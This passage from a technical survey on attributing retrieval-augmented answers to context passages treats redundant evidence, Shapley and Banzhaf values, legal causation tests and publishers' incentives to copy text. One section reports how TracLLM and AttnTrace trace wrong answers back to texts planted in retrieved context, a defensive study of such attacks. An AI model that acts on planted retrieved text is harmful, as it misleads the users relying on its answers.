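These lists require a cutoff for what counts as keeping the answer. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that "1931" has a probability of 0.95 with one copy of the date and 0.97 with two. The copies are substitutes at a cutoff of 0.9 but jointly necessary at 0.96. A report should therefore include the cutoff and, ideally, a check that the sets stay the same when the cutoff changes slightly.

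Finding one minimal sufficient set takes only one run per passage. Start with the full context and try removing each passage in turn. If the answer survives, leave the passage out, and if not, put it back. In the two-step example, with the order A, B, C:

1. Remove A. B and C still give the answer, so A stays out.
2. Remove B. C alone loses the answer, so B goes back.
3. Remove C. B alone loses the answer, so C goes back.

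The result is {B, C}. If the search had tried B first, it would have found {A, C}. This procedure keeps whichever interchangeable passage it tries last, so the set from a single search can look as arbitrary as a credit score that favours one copy.

Any other minimal sufficient set must lack B or C. Without B, {A, C} still works and can't be made smaller. Without C, nothing works, so {C} is a blocking set. A third minimal sufficient set would have to lack C, which is impossible, or lack both A and B, but C alone isn't enough. The lists are now complete, after six ablations.

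Running the search in reverse finds blocking sets. It starts with no passages, adds them one at a time, and removes any passage that restores the answer. The passages left out at the end form a minimal blocking set. With three facts in five passages each, finding the three blocking sets takes about 45 runs. Proving that there is no fourth takes another 125, one for each way of keeping a single copy of every fact.

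To explain why a search engine ranks a document highly, *CREDENCE* (2023) uses brute force to find the smallest set of sentences whose removal would drop the document out of the top results. It tests every removal of one sentence before any removal of two, and so on, which guarantees that no smaller set exists. Within each size, it starts with the sentences that share the most words with the query. But if five of 20 passages repeat a fact, such a search must test all 6,195 removals of up to four passages before it reaches the right five. The search that adds passages back would take 20 runs. Ranking a document usually takes much less computation than running a large language model, so brute force is more practical in *CREDENCE*'s setting.

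Two systems for question answering use simpler versions of these ideas. *RADAR* (2026), a defence against false texts planted in a search collection, has the model answer from each retrieved document separately. It discards documents that give no useful answer, then checks which of the remaining answers agree or conflict. This amounts to testing whether each passage is sufficient on its own. It would find both {A} and {B} in three runs for the either-or example, but it would find no sufficient passage in the two-step example, because no single passage gives the date of the longest bridge.

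*Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data* (2024) groups redundant passages into clusters, removes one whole cluster at a time, and has the model write a new answer. It repeats this several times for each cluster and averages how similar the new answers are to the original. If A and B are in the same cluster, the answer loses the date when that cluster is removed, as it should.

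The clustering is the weak point. A county register and an engineer's diary may describe the bridge's opening in such different words that they end up in separate clusters, and then each cluster scores close to zero. A cluster might also combine passages that resemble each other but contain different facts. The similarity measure, which compares embeddings of the two answers, could miss a change from "1931" to "1932". Still, choosing which groups to test this way takes little compute, and the ablation then shows whether removing a group changes the answer.

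### When another passage makes the answer worse

The searches above assume that extra passages never hurt. *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (2026) lists missing evidence and interference from retrieved text among the possible reasons for a wrong answer. Interference can affect right answers too. Suppose passage E misprints the bridge's date as 1913. The model answers "1931" given A alone, B alone, or A, B and E together, but "1913" given E and only one of the others.

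A search for a sufficient set might try removing A, then B, then E. Removing A leaves B and E, which don't produce the answer, so A goes back. B goes back for the same reason. E can be removed, so the search returns {A, B}, although either passage would be enough without E. Repeating the search until nothing more can be removed solves this case, but takes up to 36 runs for eight passages, rather than 8. Even then, it can miss a smaller set that requires removing two passages at once, for example when two misleading texts cancel each other out.

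The two lists no longer determine each other either. Removing A from the full context loses the answer, but removing both A and E keeps it. A is sufficient only in a context without E, so the report has to specify which other passages were present. The interaction index also becomes misleading. The interaction between A and B is −1 without E, because they are substitutes, and +1 with E, because both are needed to outweigh the misprint. The average is 0, the same as for two unrelated passages.

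Removing text also shortens the prompt and moves the other passages. *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* controls for these side effects by putting substitute text of the same length in the same position. This would also help in a set search, which often compares contexts of very different lengths.

### One, the other, either or both

For two inputs, a four-way label can replace the lists. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) use one in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* for models that read both text and images. The model answers once with both inputs and once with each alone. If only one input reproduces the joint answer, the label is that input. If both do, the label is EITHER, and if neither does, it is BOTH.

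Passages A and B in the either-or example get EITHER. In the two-step example, they get EITHER if C stays in the context. If B is left out, A and C get BOTH. Assigning these labels requires only the written answers, not token probabilities. But without a fourth run that omits both passages, the passages would also get EITHER if the model answered from memory.

Javadov and colleagues also asked ten models what they would have answered from each input alone, and compared these claims with what the models actually did. In two tasks, the text and the image contained the same information about a mathematical problem. The models' claims implied EITHER for 92.6 percent of items in one task and 88.3 percent in the other, but the actual rates were 80.9 and 54.6 percent. The 54.6 percent rate shows that two sources can contain the same information without being interchangeable for a model, perhaps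 because it reads one format better.

On 55 driving questions, where the inputs were two groups of camera views, the error went the other way. The models claimed EITHER for 41.3 percent of items, but the actual rate was 59.3 percent. The claims and the actual answers came from differently worded prompts, which may explain part of the gaps. Even so, asking a model whether either source would have sufficed is a poor substitute for removing each in turn and checking the answer.

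### Responsibility for an outcome with several causes

A court usually has to decide whether a person caused an injury before holding them liable for it (Wright and Puppe, 2016, *Causation*). The usual criterion is the *but-for test*, under which a person caused the injury if it would not have happened without their conduct. If two people start separate fires and either fire would have burned down the house, neither person passes the test. A leave-one-out score applies the same test to a passage, so it fails in the same way when either of two passages would have sufficed.

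Wright and Puppe reject the but-for test as inadequate and argue for a broader one, *NESS*, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Richard Wright developed NESS in 1985. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces it to a nearly identical test by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, and to the philosopher J. L. Mackie.

Halpern (2014) gives a precise version in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*. An event is a cause if it belongs to a set of events that all occurred, and that set is sufficient for the outcome but would not be without the event. Passage $i$ passes this test if the context contains a set $S$ with $v(S)=1$ and $v(S\setminus\{i\})=0$. If adding passages never makes a sufficient set insufficient, the passages that pass are exactly those in at least one minimal sufficient set. A and B pass in both examples, C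 passes in the two-step example, and D fails.

Wright's pollution example applies the test to a larger group. In the version in the adambrown.info reading notes *wright causation in tort law*, seven factories each discharge one unit of a pollutant, and five units are enough to cause an injury. No factory's unit is necessary or sufficient for the injury, but each is necessary to a set of five that is sufficient, so all seven are causes.

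NESS gives only a yes or no, so it can't distinguish the sole source of a fact from one of fifty copies. In 2004, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, defined a *degree of responsibility*:

$$\text{responsibility}_i=\frac{1}{1+m_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is the smallest number of changes that would make the outcome depend on $i$. If the outcome already depends on $i$, $m_i$ is 0. A non-cause has a responsibility of 0. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each winning vote has a responsibility of 1. If the result is 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each vote has a responsibility of 1/6.

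For passages, the changes are removals. In the either-or example, A becomes critical once B is removed, and vice versa, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. In the two-step example, C is already critical and has a responsibility of 1, while A and B have 1/2 each. These numbers sum to 2 rather than 1 because they aren't shares of a total. They are easier to interpret than the corresponding Shapley values, 2/3 for C and 1/6 each for A and B, because a responsibility of 1/2 means that the passage has exactly one backup. With five copies of the date, C still has 1 and each copy has 1/5, so the extra copies don't shift credit to C.

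When extra passages never hurt, the degree is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal blocking set that contains the passage. Calculating it can therefore take as much computation as the searches already described, and Chockler and Halpern report that the general problem is computationally hard even when every variable has only two values.

The formula is one choice among several. Halpern calls it "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions an alternative, $1/2^{m_i}$, which falls faster as the number of changes grows. For a simple group of $k$ copies, the original formula gives each copy its Shapley value, $1/k$, and the alternative gives each its Banzhaf value, $2^{-(k-1)}$. Halpern reports that psychologists have found some evidence that people judge responsibility roughly in line with the original formula, though later work suggests that they also consider how many different changes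 would make an event critical.

### Did the model use both copies or only one?

The model could have reached its answer in the either-or example in two ways. In what philosophers call *overdetermination*, it used both A and B, though either would have been enough. In *pre-emption*, it took the date from A and would have used B only if A had been missing.

In a standard example discussed by Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Both throws are accurate, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle. Most people would say that Suzy broke it and Billy didn't. Yet a model that records only who threw assigns each of them a responsibility of 1/2, because the bottle breaks if either of them throws. It would break under the same conditions if the rocks had arrived together.

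The value function $v$ has the same limitation. It records whether the model still gives the answer with A alone, B alone, both or neither, and these four results are the same under overdetermination and pre-emption. Every score, interaction, set and degree of responsibility in this section is calculated from $v$, so none of them can show which process occurred. More ablations wouldn't help, because removing A creates a new situation in which the model may read B for the first time.

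The bottle example is resolved if the model also includes whose rock hits the bottle. Billy's throw is then no longer a cause, so his responsibility is 0. Suzy's is 1, because the bottle would have stayed whole if she hadn't thrown and Billy's rock had missed, as it did. Chockler and Halpern note that this case may be unreasonable to consider, because Billy's aim was perfect. If we exclude it, Suzy's responsibility returns to 1/2, but Billy's remains 0.

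NESS works less well here. In another example that Halpern takes from Wright, Pamela drinks tea that Claire has poisoned, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. Poisoning the tea and drinking it seem sufficient for death, so the test counts Claire's poisoning as a cause. Wright replies that the poison is a cause only if Pamela was alive when it took effect. Halpern objects that the poisoning and the drinking guarantee her death whether or not she was alive then, so the condition adds nothing to their sufficiency, and the test's definition of "sufficient" isn't clear enough to require it. For passages, the equivalent condition would be that the model actually used B, which the ablations can't show.

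An experiment on the model's internal calculations might show whether passage B contributed to the answer or was only a backup for passage A. It would remove A while holding everything that the model computed from B, and that feeds into the answer, at its values from the original run. If the answer survived, B had been contributing enough by itself, and if it disappeared, B had been only a backup. This experiment requires access to the model's internals and puts the model in a state that no real prompt would produce. Changing the date in A to 1932 and leaving B alone is easier, but the two passages then conflict, and the model may resolve the conflict by relying on a passage it hadn't used before.

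## What do experiments with repeated passages show?

Most of the scores so far used invented values of $v$, usually zeros and ones. With a real model, copies differ in wording and position, and there is rarely time to run every ablation. Nematov and colleagues compared the main scoring methods under these conditions. They took 100 general questions from Natural Questions and 100 biomedical ones from BioASQ, and supplied ten documents with each question. Five could contribute to the answer, four were on the same topic but didn't help, and one was irrelevant. Three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, wrote the answers.

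### Finding the most damaging removal

For each question, Nematov and colleagues removed every possible pair of documents and noted which pair lowered the answer's log-probability most. They did the same with groups of three, four and five. *Precision* here is the share of a method's top-scoring documents that belong to the most damaging group of the same size. These are the results for Mistral 7B, with the precision of a random guess for comparison:

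| Method | Natural Questions, pairs | Natural Questions, fives | BioASQ, pairs | BioASQ, fives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| ContextCite, 100 ablations | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| KernelSHAP, 100 ablations | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Exact Shapley, 1,024 ablations | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

On Natural Questions, leave-one-out did far worse than the other methods, and for groups of five it was only slightly better than guessing. Repeated facts would produce this pattern. On BioASQ, it came much closer to the other methods for pairs, perhaps because the biomedical documents repeated one another less. But the figures are hard to interpret because the researchers didn't measure how many of the five relevant documents were interchangeable. If all five stated the same decisive fact, removing two would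 barely affect the answer, and small differences in wording would determine which pair was the "most damaging".

Even exact Shapley values missed about a fifth of the documents. Nematov and colleagues attribute this to dependencies between documents, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose an answer gives the Pellin Bridge's date, which passages A and B both state, and its length, which only E states. The date contributes 1 to $v$ and the length 0.6. Removing A and B together lowers $v$ by 1, more than removing any other pair. But the Shapley values are 0.6 for E and 0.5 each for A and B, so the two top-scoring passages are E and either A or B. Removing those two lowers $v$ by only 0.6. The Shapley values are correct, but scores for single passages can't show that A and B matter most as a pair.

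### Does the first copy get more credit?

The same researchers wrote 20 sets of documents about fictional places, each with two near-duplicates that answered the question and eight documents that didn't. They put the duplicates first in the context and ran each question with the duplicates in both orders. In the example they print, the greeting question described earlier, whichever duplicate came first scored higher, but it also supplied the answer's wording.

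The borrowed wording alone could produce the gap that the researchers attribute to position. Suppose the answer uses A's wording, and its log-probability is −20 with neither passage, −2 with A alone, −5 with B alone and −2 with both. Position has no effect in this example, yet the scores are unequal:

| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 0 |
| Shapley | 10.5 | 7.5 |

If the model then sees B first and borrows B's wording instead, the scores swap.

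Two further experiments could test whether position or wording explains the higher score. One would keep the first answer fixed and swap the passages. The higher score should move to B if position matters and stay with A if wording matters. The other would use exact duplicates, so that wording could not explain any difference in score.

There is some evidence that position matters too. In another printed example, two documents describe different functions of a fictional loom. Nematov and colleagues found that whichever document came first scored higher, although the model gave the same answer in both orders. Wording can't explain this gap, because it moved with the order while the answer stayed the same. The evidence for duplicates is thin, though, since the paper illustrates the effect with one question and gives no average over the 20 sets.

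### Can scores tell duplicates from complementary documents?

The loom documents are *complementary*, meaning each supplies a different part of the answer. Nematov and colleagues conclude that utility values alone are not enough to distinguish complementary documents from duplicates, because in both cases one document scores high and the other slightly lower.

A list of Shapley values doesn't show whether two documents are duplicates or complementary, but the value function $v$ behind it does. Two complementary documents with equally important facts contribute independently, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2, the same as a duplicate, but their interaction is 0 instead of −1. Calculating exact Shapley values for ten documents requires $v$ for all 1,024 subsets, so calculating the interaction would need no further runs of the model.

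The loom example is also a poor test of the claim. The question is what two functions the loom performs, but the printed answer is only that it "performs two functions". The printed answer may be incomplete, since a judge model marked all of Mistral's answers to the complementary questions correct. If it is complete, neither document's particular fact had much effect on it.

Another 20 question sets needed two documents in sequence, like the two-step example without its spare copy. One question asks for the salary of a planet's most popular actor. A linking document identifies her, and another document gives her salary. In both orders, every method gave the salary document a higher score, and averages over all the sets showed the same tendency for each model. Nematov and colleagues say that the methods underestimate the linking document. But the salary document also names the actor and calls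 her one of the highest earners, so a model could plausibly write most of the answer from that document alone. If the other eight documents are irrelevant, the difference between the two documents' Shapley values equals the difference between their values of $v$ when each is used alone. The salary document's higher score may therefore be correct for this $v$.

### Tracing an answer to a text planted several times

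With ordinary questions, nobody knows which passages the model relied on. Researchers can instead plant texts that lead the model to a wrong answer it would rarely give otherwise, then check whether an attribution method finds them. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) and *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to develop tools for investigating attacks. In their main tests on retrieved text, each context held 50 passages, five of them planted. Any one of the five could generally produce the wrong answer, so this is close to the either-or example with five copies.

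Each method named five passages. The table gives the share that were planted, with Llama-3.1-8B as the model. A random guess would score 0.10.

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Seconds per answer, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 32.5 |
| Each passage alone | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 1.8 |
| Shapley, 10 random orders | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 152.2 |
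| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 179.5 |
| TracLLM | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 144.2 |
| AT2 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| AttnTrace | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 8.5 |

Leave-one-out missed most of the planted texts, as expected from the calculations. Testing each passage alone did well because no other copies were present to affect the result, and it took a small fraction of the computation that Shapley or ContextCite needed.

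TracLLM reduces the number of model runs by scoring groups of passages before single passages. To find five passages, it divides the context into at most ten groups, keeps the five with the highest scores, splits each in half and repeats until every group holds one passage. It scores each group by several methods, including leave-one-out, Shapley and the group alone, then rescales the scores and takes the highest.

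Wang and colleagues prove that this search finds every copy in an idealised either-or game if it uses exact Shapley values and looks for at least as many passages as there are copies. In that game, every group that contains a copy scores above zero, and all other groups score exactly zero. If there are five copies, for example, at most five groups can contain one, so the search never discards those groups. With real probabilities, irrelevant groups can also score above zero, and the guarantee no longer applies.

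They also varied the number of planted texts. *Recall* is the share of planted texts that the method found, averaged here over the three collections:

| Planted texts | Recall, each passage alone | Recall, TracLLM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

TracLLM's recall probably fell because repeated texts get weaker scores. Finding all five texts with only five guesses is harder than finding one, but this is also true when each passage is tested alone, and recall didn't fall with that method. TracLLM's advantage over testing each passage alone is clearest when the answer needs two texts together. In one such test with GPT-4o-mini, TracLLM found 91 percent of the planted texts, while testing each passage alone found 36 percent.

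If there are more copies than TracLLM is set to find, it can remove the passages it found and run again until the answer changes. With ten copies planted in long documents, this process took an average of 2.11 rounds and found 80 percent of the passages that contained planted text. The wrong answer appeared in 79 percent of cases before the passages were removed and in 1 percent afterwards. The removed passages therefore nearly always contained a blocking set, though not necessarily a minimal one.

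### Averaging only the largest contributions

TracLLM also changes how it calculates Shapley scores. It averages only the largest 20 percent of a passage's contributions across the sampled random orders, rather than all of them.

With $k$ interchangeable copies, a copy contributes 1 in the fraction $1/k$ of orders in which it arrives first, and 0 in the rest. If we average only the largest fraction $\beta$ of contributions, the score becomes

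$$\min\left(1,\frac{1}{k\beta}\right)$$

| Copies | Ordinary average | Largest 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

With up to five copies, at least a fifth of a copy's contributions across all possible orders are ones, so the zeros no longer lower its score. But TracLLM uses only 20 random orders by default, which leaves four contributions to average. A copy will sometimes arrive first in fewer than four of the 20 orders, so the expected score with five copies is about 0.83 instead of 1.

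Selecting the largest contributions also raises the scores of irrelevant passages. If an irrelevant passage's contributions vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, its four largest average about 0.13. But the gap between a copy and an irrelevant passage grows from 0.2 to about 0.7, while the standard deviation of the irrelevant passage's score grows much less, from 0.02 to about 0.03.

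Wang and colleagues justify the change by joint necessity, not repetition. If two passages are useful only together, each contributes only when it arrives after the other, so the ordinary average halves its score. The two-step example combines joint necessity with repetition. A contributes 1 in only one of the six orders, where it arrives after C and before B. Averaging only the largest fifth of each passage's contributions across all orders raises A's score from 1/6 to 5/6 and C's from 2/3 to 1.

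In tests on Natural Questions with five planted texts, this averaging raised TracLLM's precision from 0.78 to as much as 0.90. These tests used Shapley scores alone, so the gain didn't come from combining several scoring methods. The complete method, which also combines scoring methods, scored 0.89 on the same collection, so the combination added no clear benefit. Averaging had only a slight effect in long documents with three planted copies.

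More sampling may work about as well. Ordinary Shapley estimates from 20 orders of all 50 passages also scored 0.89, but took about twice as long as TracLLM. This suggests that the averaging partly makes up for losses in TracLLM's faster group search.

The resulting scores are no longer shares of the whole context's effect. Five copies can each score close to 1, so their total far exceeds that effect, and each copy scores the same whether there are two or five. The scores suit an investigator who wants to find every copy, but they can't be used to divide a payment. If TracLLM kept only a passage's largest contribution across all possible orders, a passage in these games would score 1 exactly when it passed the NESS test.

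### When copies compete for attention

AttnTrace uses attention weights instead of ablations. Each attention head distributes a total weight of 1, so several copies may have to share the weight that a single copy would have received. Wang and colleagues confirmed this on HotpotQA. As they planted more texts in a context of constant length, the highest attention weight on any planted token fell steadily.

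They also derived an upper limit. If $m$ tokens can lead to the answer, the highest attention weight among them satisfies

$$\alpha_{\max}\le\frac{1}{1+(m-1)e^{-\delta}}$$

where $\delta$ depends on how much the model's internal representations of those tokens differ. If the representations are identical, $\delta$ is 0 and the limit is $1/m$. For copies with one such token each, this equals the Shapley share, though here it comes from competition for attention and not from a rule for dividing credit.

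AttnTrace's remedy is to draw 30 random subsets, each with 40 percent of the passages, and average the attention scores over them. Suppose the copies present always share the attention equally. With five copies in the full context, each gets 0.20. In a random subset, a copy that is present competes with fewer others, and its average share is about

$$\frac{1-0.6^5}{5\times0.4}\approx0.46$$

AttnTrace also scores each passage by the five tokens that get the most attention, because attention to the rest is mostly noise. Its precision on HotpotQA was 0.95, compared with 0.75 for averaging the attention to all of a passage's tokens.

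These results are also relevant to how AT2 treats copies, which its own tests did not settle. AT2 scored 0.66 on Natural Questions, well below the 0.87 for simple averaging. The heads that AT2 weights most heavily may attend to only some of the copies. Wang and colleagues mention two other possible causes, which are that attention is diluted and that AT2 learned its head weights on different tasks.

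Random subsets make copies easier to find, but the results reflect the original run less closely. The model might attend mainly to A when given the full context, but to B in a subset without A. Averaging over subsets therefore finds both, but obscures which one the model attended to when it wrote the answer.

Wang and colleagues also tested planted answers from GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and other closed models. Because these models' attention weights are unavailable, the researchers used Llama-3.1-8B to trace the answers to the planted texts. With three planted texts per question, it found 97 percent of those behind GPT-5's answers on Natural Questions. This shows that a small model can find texts that lead to a given answer, but not how much GPT-5 relied on each one.

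### A test in which copies should score zero

RISE is designed to give no credit to exact copies. Sengupta and colleagues tested it mainly with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They took 20 cases from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and added redundant material by duplicating instructions, rewording text or inserting overlapping chunks. They compared scores only when the model's output stayed the same. *Rank stability* is the correlation between the rankings before and after the change. *Dup-Split* measures how much credit spreads across duplicates, and a lower score is meant to be better.

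| Method | Rank stability | Dup-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Removing units | 0.81 | 0.73 |

Sengupta and colleagues highlight RISE's low Dup-Split, but attention has a lower one. RISE also has the least stable rankings. They argue that this instability is expected because RISE moves credit from repeated text to unique text. But under their Proposition 1, adding redundant text should leave the original scores unchanged.

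Another 30 cases used chunks that overlapped by 70 percent. RISE spread almost no credit across the overlap, with an index of 0.014 compared with 0.845 for attention. But leave-one-out, which removes one unit at a time, also had an index of 0.014, so the test provides no evidence that RISE improves on it. The two methods also had identical results in a check of whether removing the top-scoring units harmed the answer more than removing the bottom-scoring ones.

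RISE could do badly on that check if the duplicates contained the answer. In the either-or example, RISE gives A and B scores of zero, which would rank them at the bottom with the irrelevant passages, but removing both would lose the answer. The average result was positive, which suggests this wasn't typical of the 30 cases.

A separate example uses RISE-Lite, a simpler version of the method. Scoring each unit by removing it gave 92 percent of the credit to the user's question, while RISE-Lite gave the question almost none and divided the credit among the system instruction and three context passages. Sengupta and colleagues count this as an improvement because removing the question disrupts any answer. But the question usually determines which fact the model takes from a passage. By RISE's definition, the question should score near zero only if the rest of the prompt makes it unnecessary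 for predicting the output.

The Dup-Split measure counts credit for a copy as an error, and so assumes what RISE is meant to show. A method scores well if it gives both copies zero, even when the answer depends entirely on the fact they share. A Shapley value that divides the credit equally between the copies scores badly, however accurately it reflects $v$.

### What would a correct score be?

The planted-text tests use the opposite standard from Dup-Split. A method is supposed to find every copy, so it does well when it scores them all high, and zeros for all of them count as failures. Nematov and colleagues' test of damaging removals also rewards high scores for both copies when the pair matters most. A method could therefore do very well in one paper and poorly in another with the same scores.

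Even the tests that favour high scores check only whether a method finds the copies, not how it divides credit between them. The same is true of *MaxShapley*'s comparison with human labels. These experiments can support using a method to find repeated evidence, but they can't show that paying publishers according to its shares would be fair.

Planted texts are also easier to study than most real repetition. They were written to produce one particular wrong answer, and nearly every copy can do so alone. News articles about the Pellin Bridge would overlap only in part, with one giving the exact date and another only the year. It would be hard to say in advance which of these passages a method should find.

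## What happens to credit when sources copy one another?

The owner of a passage can publish it more than once. Suppose two newspapers, A and B, each publish a passage that gives the Pellin Bridge's opening date, and the context contains only these two passages. Either one is enough to answer the question, so each newspaper gets half of the credit under both the Shapley and the Banzhaf value. Newspaper A then puts its passage on a second website, and the retriever returns both copies along with B's passage. The answer is no better, but the context now has three substitutes, and A owns two of them.

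| Copies A publishes | Shapley, A's total | Banzhaf, A's total | Banzhaf, B | A's share of all Banzhaf credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 5/32 | 1/32 | 5/6 |

Under the Shapley value, one extra copy raises A's total from 1/2 to 2/3, and B loses what A gains. Under the Banzhaf value, A's total stays at 1/2 after the first extra copy and falls with further copies, but B's value falls faster. If a company divides a fixed budget in proportion to Banzhaf values, A therefore gets 2/3 of the money after one extra copy, the same as under Shapley.

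### Why one extra copy leaves the Banzhaf total unchanged

This happens because joining two passages doesn't change their total Banzhaf value (the merging property described earlier). *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (Lehrer, 1988) used a property of this kind to single out the Banzhaf value from all other semivalues. *Amalgamating players, symmetry and the Banzhaf value* (Casajus, 2010) proved that the dummy player axiom is the only other axiom needed.

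Joining A's two copies restores the original game, in which A's passage is worth 1/2, so the two copies must be worth 1/2 in total.

The property covers only the two passages that are joined, so the values of the others can change. If A has three copies, each is worth 1/8. Joining two of them gives a document worth 1/4, as the property requires, but also raises the third copy from 1/8 to 1/4. The total therefore rises from 3/8 with three separate copies to 1/2 after two are joined.

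Because the other values change, the property doesn't hold for shares. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009) shows this for votes that must be unanimous. Each of $n$ voters has a share of $1/n$, but $k$ voters who merge have only $1/(n-k+1)$ between them, under both Shapley and rescaled Banzhaf values. Splitting a passage can therefore raise its publisher's share, just as copying it can. If the answer needs A and C and there is no B, each gets 1/2. If C's publisher splits its passage into two pages that are both necessary, the answer needs three passages, and C's publisher gets 2/3.

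### When does copying pay?

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, studied copying in games with diminishing returns, where a passage never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set within it. They also assumed that a copy adds nothing to a set that already contains another copy. A scoring method is *replication-robust* if copying a passage never raises its owner's total score.

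The Shapley value is provably not replication-robust, meaning that an owner can gain credit by copying a passage. The owner's total rises with every copy, the first extra copy brings the largest gain, and the total approaches what the passage is worth alone. This happens because the Shapley value averages what each passage adds over every order in which the passages could arrive. Only the earliest of an owner's copies adds anything, but more copies make an early arrival more likely, and with diminishing returns an early arrival adds more.

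In one of their examples with three players, a player adds 3 on average when it arrives first, 2 when it arrives second and 1 when it arrives last. Its Shapley value is the average, 2. After the player makes one copy, the chances that its earliest copy arrives before both rivals, between them or after them are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Its total becomes

$$3\cdot\tfrac12+2\cdot\tfrac13+1\cdot\tfrac16=\tfrac73$$

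and with unlimited copies it would approach 3. The Banzhaf value and the leave-one-out score are both replication-robust, and both totals tend to zero as the number of copies grows.

The either-or example has diminishing returns, but the two-step example doesn't, because A adds nothing alone and 1 once C is present. Extra copies of the date in the two-step example move credit to C. When A has two copies, its total stays at 1/6 and B's value falls to 1/12. With a third copy, A's total falls to 0.15 and B's to 1/20. If payment came from Shapley values based on ablation, A's owner would have no reason to copy the date except to lower B's payment.

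*MaxShapley*'s value function restores the incentive to copy. Han and colleagues use the example of choosing hospital sites, where each customer's benefit comes from the best open site and the total is the sum over customers. *MaxShapley* uses the same formula, with sources as sites and key points as customers, so the theorem about copying applies to it. In the two-step example with equally weighted key points, a second copy raises A's total from 1/4 to 1/3, lowers B's from 1/4 to 1/6, and leaves C's at 1/2.

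Han and colleagues also simulated a market for training data in which one seller copied its dataset. On three classification tasks, the seller's share of the payments rose under Shapley but not under Banzhaf, whereas in the newspaper example the Banzhaf share rises. This is likely because the other sellers' data still improved the classifier when the copied data was present, so their Banzhaf values didn't shrink towards zero, while newspaper B adds nothing once A's passage is there. Banzhaf shares therefore protect a rival least when it is a perfect substitute, as is usual when several sites report one fact.

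The researchers also propose a *Robust Shapley value*, which reduces the weight on small sets. It gives the two newspapers 1/2 each before copying. After copying, each of the three passages gets 1/6, so A's total falls to 1/3. But B's total falls to 1/6, so A's share of the credit is again 2/3.

### Sharing among groups first

Changing the weights can't restore an even split between the newspapers, because the three passages get equal scores by symmetry and A owns two of them. An even split requires information about which passages belong together, and $v$ doesn't contain it.

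The *Owen value*, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, takes the groups as input. It first divides the credit among the groups, as the Shapley value would if each group were a single passage, and then divides each group's credit among its members. Equivalently, it averages only over arrival orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively.

Suppose we group the newspapers' passages by publisher. A's group and B's group are each enough for the answer, so each gets 1/2 of the credit, and A's two copies get 1/4 each. More copies from A would split A's half further without changing B's.

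In the two-step example, we can group by fact instead, with C in one group and A and B in the other. Four of the six arrival orders keep A and B together:

| Arrival order | Credit goes to |
|---|---|
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |
| A, B, C | C |
| B, A, C | C |

Grouping by fact gives C 1/2 and A and B 1/4 each. The ordinary Shapley value gives C 2/3 because it also counts the two orders in which C arrives between A and B and gets the credit. Grouping therefore stops extra copies of the date from moving credit to C. The grouped shares match *MaxShapley*'s division with equal weights.

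However, grouping by fact doesn't stop a publisher from gaining credit by copying its own passage. All three newspaper passages state the same fact, so they would form one group, and A's owner would again get two of the three equal shares. Preventing both problems requires grouping passages by fact, then by publisher within each fact. If A's owner publishes its passage twice in the two-step example, C gets 1/2, B gets 1/4 and A's two copies get 1/8 each.

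How passages are grouped can affect credit more than the choice of formula. If one company owns both A and C, grouping by publisher puts them together, and together they are enough to produce the answer without B. B's credit then falls from 1/6 to zero, even though the passages and the model are the same.

Publishers can't be left to choose the groups, because the choice affects how much they earn. A's owner loses money by admitting that it also owns the second website, while a company that owns both A and C gains by declaring the shared ownership. Whoever divides the money has to decide, preferably under rules that the publishers accept in advance. Enforcing those rules requires records of who owns which site, but Han and colleagues point out that a copier's identity and the number of copies are often private.

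An owner may also disguise its copies by changing them slightly. Han and colleagues show that the changes themselves gain the owner little. If an altered copy adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the value of any set that contains another copy, an owner with $m$ altered copies gains at most $m\varepsilon$ more than it would with exact copies. The greater danger is that whoever forms the groups won't recognise the altered text as a copy.

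In some cases, the right way to group sources depends on what the payment is for. If five separately owned newspapers print the same agency article, grouping by owner gives five groups, which rewards publishing the news, while grouping by origin gives one, which rewards reporting it. Comparing the texts can't settle which the payment should reward.

### What could each group earn alone?

A different approach asks whether any group of creators would do better by leaving. Harris, Prasad and Trockman (2026), in *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core*, apply this idea to creators whose work appears in a model's context. The *core* is the set of all divisions under which no group gets less than it could earn alone. If $u_i$ is creator $i$'s share, the conditions are

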